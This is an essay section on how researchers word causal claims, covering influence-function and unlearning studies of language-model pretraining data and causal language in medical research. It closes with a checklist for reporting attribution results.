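### Rewriting published sentences

The title of Ruis and colleagues' paper, *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, explains why models can reason. The paper itself makes the narrower claim that procedural knowledge drives *influence* on the reasoning that models write out, which explains why some documents have high scores.

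They are careful to distinguish influence from causation, putting "caused" in quotation marks when they describe their aim of finding the documents behind an answer. They also write that they know of no work showing that influence functions predict effects on the accuracy of generated text, so they use loss as a proxy and check it with an experiment that removes fine-tuning data.

They discuss the possibility that the models rely on rare documents that the sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed, which would reverse their conclusion. They consider this unlikely, partly because the top-ranked documents are clearly relevant. They conclude that research of this kind can provide "evidence, and not proof".

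A more accurate title would be "Pretraining documents that demonstrate procedures have high estimated influence on simple mathematical reasoning". This wording doesn't imply that anyone has trained a model without those documents.

The question in Matlin and colleagues' original title, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, assumes that social reasoning comes from some identifiable part of the corpus, and it treats performance on SocialIQA as social reasoning. The August title, *Capability Provenance in Language Models: A Case Study in Social Reasoning*, drops the question and presents social reasoning as one example. But "provenance" means origin, so the new title makes much the same assumption. "Which web pages have the most estimated influence on SocialIQA in Olmo 3?" would describe the study better.

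Matlin and colleagues are much more cautious in their limitations section. They describe attribution as an analytic lens that can't prove individual documents were necessary, and they warn that their sample doesn't represent every document in the corpus. They also present unlearning's failure to support the scores on some benchmarks as a real finding. Elsewhere, though, they say the unlearning test is meant to find out whether regions of the corpus are necessary, which unlearning alone can't establish.

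A summary can easily lose such caveats. HCAI-Lab states on one project page that unlearning significantly harmed the targeted capabilities "while leaving un-targeted capabilities intact". The paper's results contradict this. Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on ARC-Easy and by 2.1 points on SocialIQA. In another run, they targeted MMLU's social-science questions by unlearning documents about industry, the topic of the highest-scoring category for that benchmark. Scores on the other three benchmarks changed, on average, about 17 times as much as the score on the social-science questions.

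On another page, HCAI-Lab describes the effects on the other three benchmarks as "weaker, null, or reversed", which is accurate but easy to misread. Matlin and colleagues similarly call the effect "selective" on their website because it is clear only for SocialIQA. A reader could take this to mean that unlearning the documents chosen for SocialIQA left the other abilities alone. But each benchmark had its own set of documents, chosen for their influence on that benchmark. The weak results therefore mean that unlearning gave little support to the scores for the other three benchmarks. An accurate summary would be:

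> Unlearning high-scoring documents lowered SocialIQA accuracy slightly more than unlearning random documents on the same topics. The same test gave little or no support for the scores on the other three benchmarks, and some runs harmed SocialIQA more than the benchmark they targeted.

The phrase "causal drivers" can also overstate what influence scores show. Suppose someone writes that influence functions pinpoint the causal drivers of a model's harmful answers, so developers can remove them. "Causal" fairly describes what the scores are meant to estimate, but "pinpoint" and "drivers" imply that the ranking is accurate and that removing the documents would fix the problem. Researchers would have to retrain the model to establish either. A better sentence would be "Influence functions give developers a list of documents to test by removal."

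### Causal language in health research

Medical researchers have argued about causal wording for years, because many of their studies observe people without assigning them a treatment. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, a review of 66 articles on risk factors, the journal JAMA permits causal language only for randomised trials.

Observational studies often use causal language anyway. *Consistency of causal claims in observational studies* (Olarte Parra, Bertizzolo and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 60 such studies published in 2018 in *The BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *Watch your language*, a study of veterinary research, 48% of those papers used causal language consistently, 32% consistently avoided it, and 20% switched between the two. *Watch your language* also found causal wording even in veterinary studies that had not defined a particular exposure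 and outcome, and so could not have tested a cause.

Banning causal words doesn't stop papers from implying causation. Of the 66 articles on risk factors, 59 used the term "risk factor" in the text, which can mean something that merely predicts a disease or something that contributes to it. Some articles avoided openly causal language but discussed risk factors as targets for intervention, which makes sense only if changing the factor would change the disease.

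In *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber and others (2022) had reviewers rate the wording of articles from leading medical and public health journals. More than half of the reviewers thought the word "association" implied at least some causation. The reviewers were researchers, so the result doesn't show how the general public would read the word. But if researchers read a causal claim into "association", an author can't rely on the word to rule one out.

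Attribution research can blur association and causation, much as the term "risk factor" does. Matlin and colleagues call their scores associational, but they also write that their method provides "actionable targets for data curation". A developer who adds or removes a kind of page because of its score is treating the score as causal.

### When caution misleads

A cautious researcher might write only that some text "may be linked to" a skill. This claim is hard to refute because it predicts nothing specific, and readers can't tell from it what the researcher is unsure about. The scores could be noisy, the sample could have missed important documents, or the effect could come from format instead of topic, and each of these problems requires a different experiment.

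Vague wording can also understate good evidence. "Filtering the corpus reduced the models' knowledge of hazardous biology" is a causal claim, and the retraining by O'Brien and others justifies it. "Filtering was associated with less knowledge" would wrongly suggest that the researchers had only compared existing models, and a developer who read that might leave dangerous text in the next corpus.

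Someone could also argue that wording matters less than whether a method works. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar view in interpretability, that researchers should choose a measurable task related to their final goal and judge methods by their success at it. They reply that methods that succeed on one set of inputs often fail on others, and that researchers need to know why a method works to predict when it will fail.

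This reply also applies to training data. Suppose a developer's filter has removed a harmful skill from one model. The developer can't judge whether the filter will work on the next corpus without knowing how much the first result depended on the text the filter left in.

The most careful wording therefore includes the intervention, the effect and the conditions. "Unlearning these pages lowered accuracy by 1.6 points more than unlearning random ones" is more modest than "these pages drive social reasoning" and more informative than "these pages are linked to social reasoning".

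### What to report

A reader needs nine pieces of information to judge an attribution claim:

- the checkpoint that supplied the scores, and the one that the researchers changed or tested
- the corpus sample, including how they drew it and what it leaves out
- the behaviour measure, such as loss or accuracy, with the test items and their format
- the estimator and its settings, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing any rankings
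- the control, including which features it matches and which it doesn't
- the number of seeds, and whether they changed the starting parameters, the order of the text or something else
- the effect with an interval, calculated in a way that allows for related runs
- the performance that remains, next to the original score and the score expected from guessing
- the scope, meaning the model, corpus and intervention that the result covers.

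Choosing the estimator in advance keeps researchers from picking whichever method gives the most appealing ranking. Remaining performance matters because drops from 80% to 78% and from 35% to 33% are the same size, but on a three-option test only the second leaves accuracy at about chance.

The following paragraph applies the list to the main unlearning result for SocialIQA:

> Matlin and colleagues used TrackStar to estimate how strongly each of 5.68 million web pages and PDFs influences the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's loss on SocialIQA's correct answers. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each of 576 combinations of topic and format, and left out the separate collections of code, mathematics, Wikipedia articles and arXiv papers. They took document gradients from the base model and query gradients from the instruction-tuned version, and chose the details of the scoring method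 after trial runs. For each of 24 topics, they made the base model unlearn the 200 highest-scoring documents and, separately, 200 random documents on the same topic, which they did not match by format. Over three seeds per topic, unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered SocialIQA accuracy by a median of 1.6 points more than unlearning the random ones (95% interval 1.3 to 2.2 over all 72 comparisons; p = 0.022 after averaging the seeds for each topic). The original model scored 80.3%, and guessing would give 33%. In a separate experiment, the model still scored 77.6% after unlearning 2,000 documents about education and jobs. The result covers one model, one corpus and one unlearning method. It doesn't show how well a model trained without the high-scoring documents would do.

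A final version would also need the average accuracy after the 200-document runs. Matlin and colleagues would have to confirm the size of the random sets, because the published accounts give different sizes.
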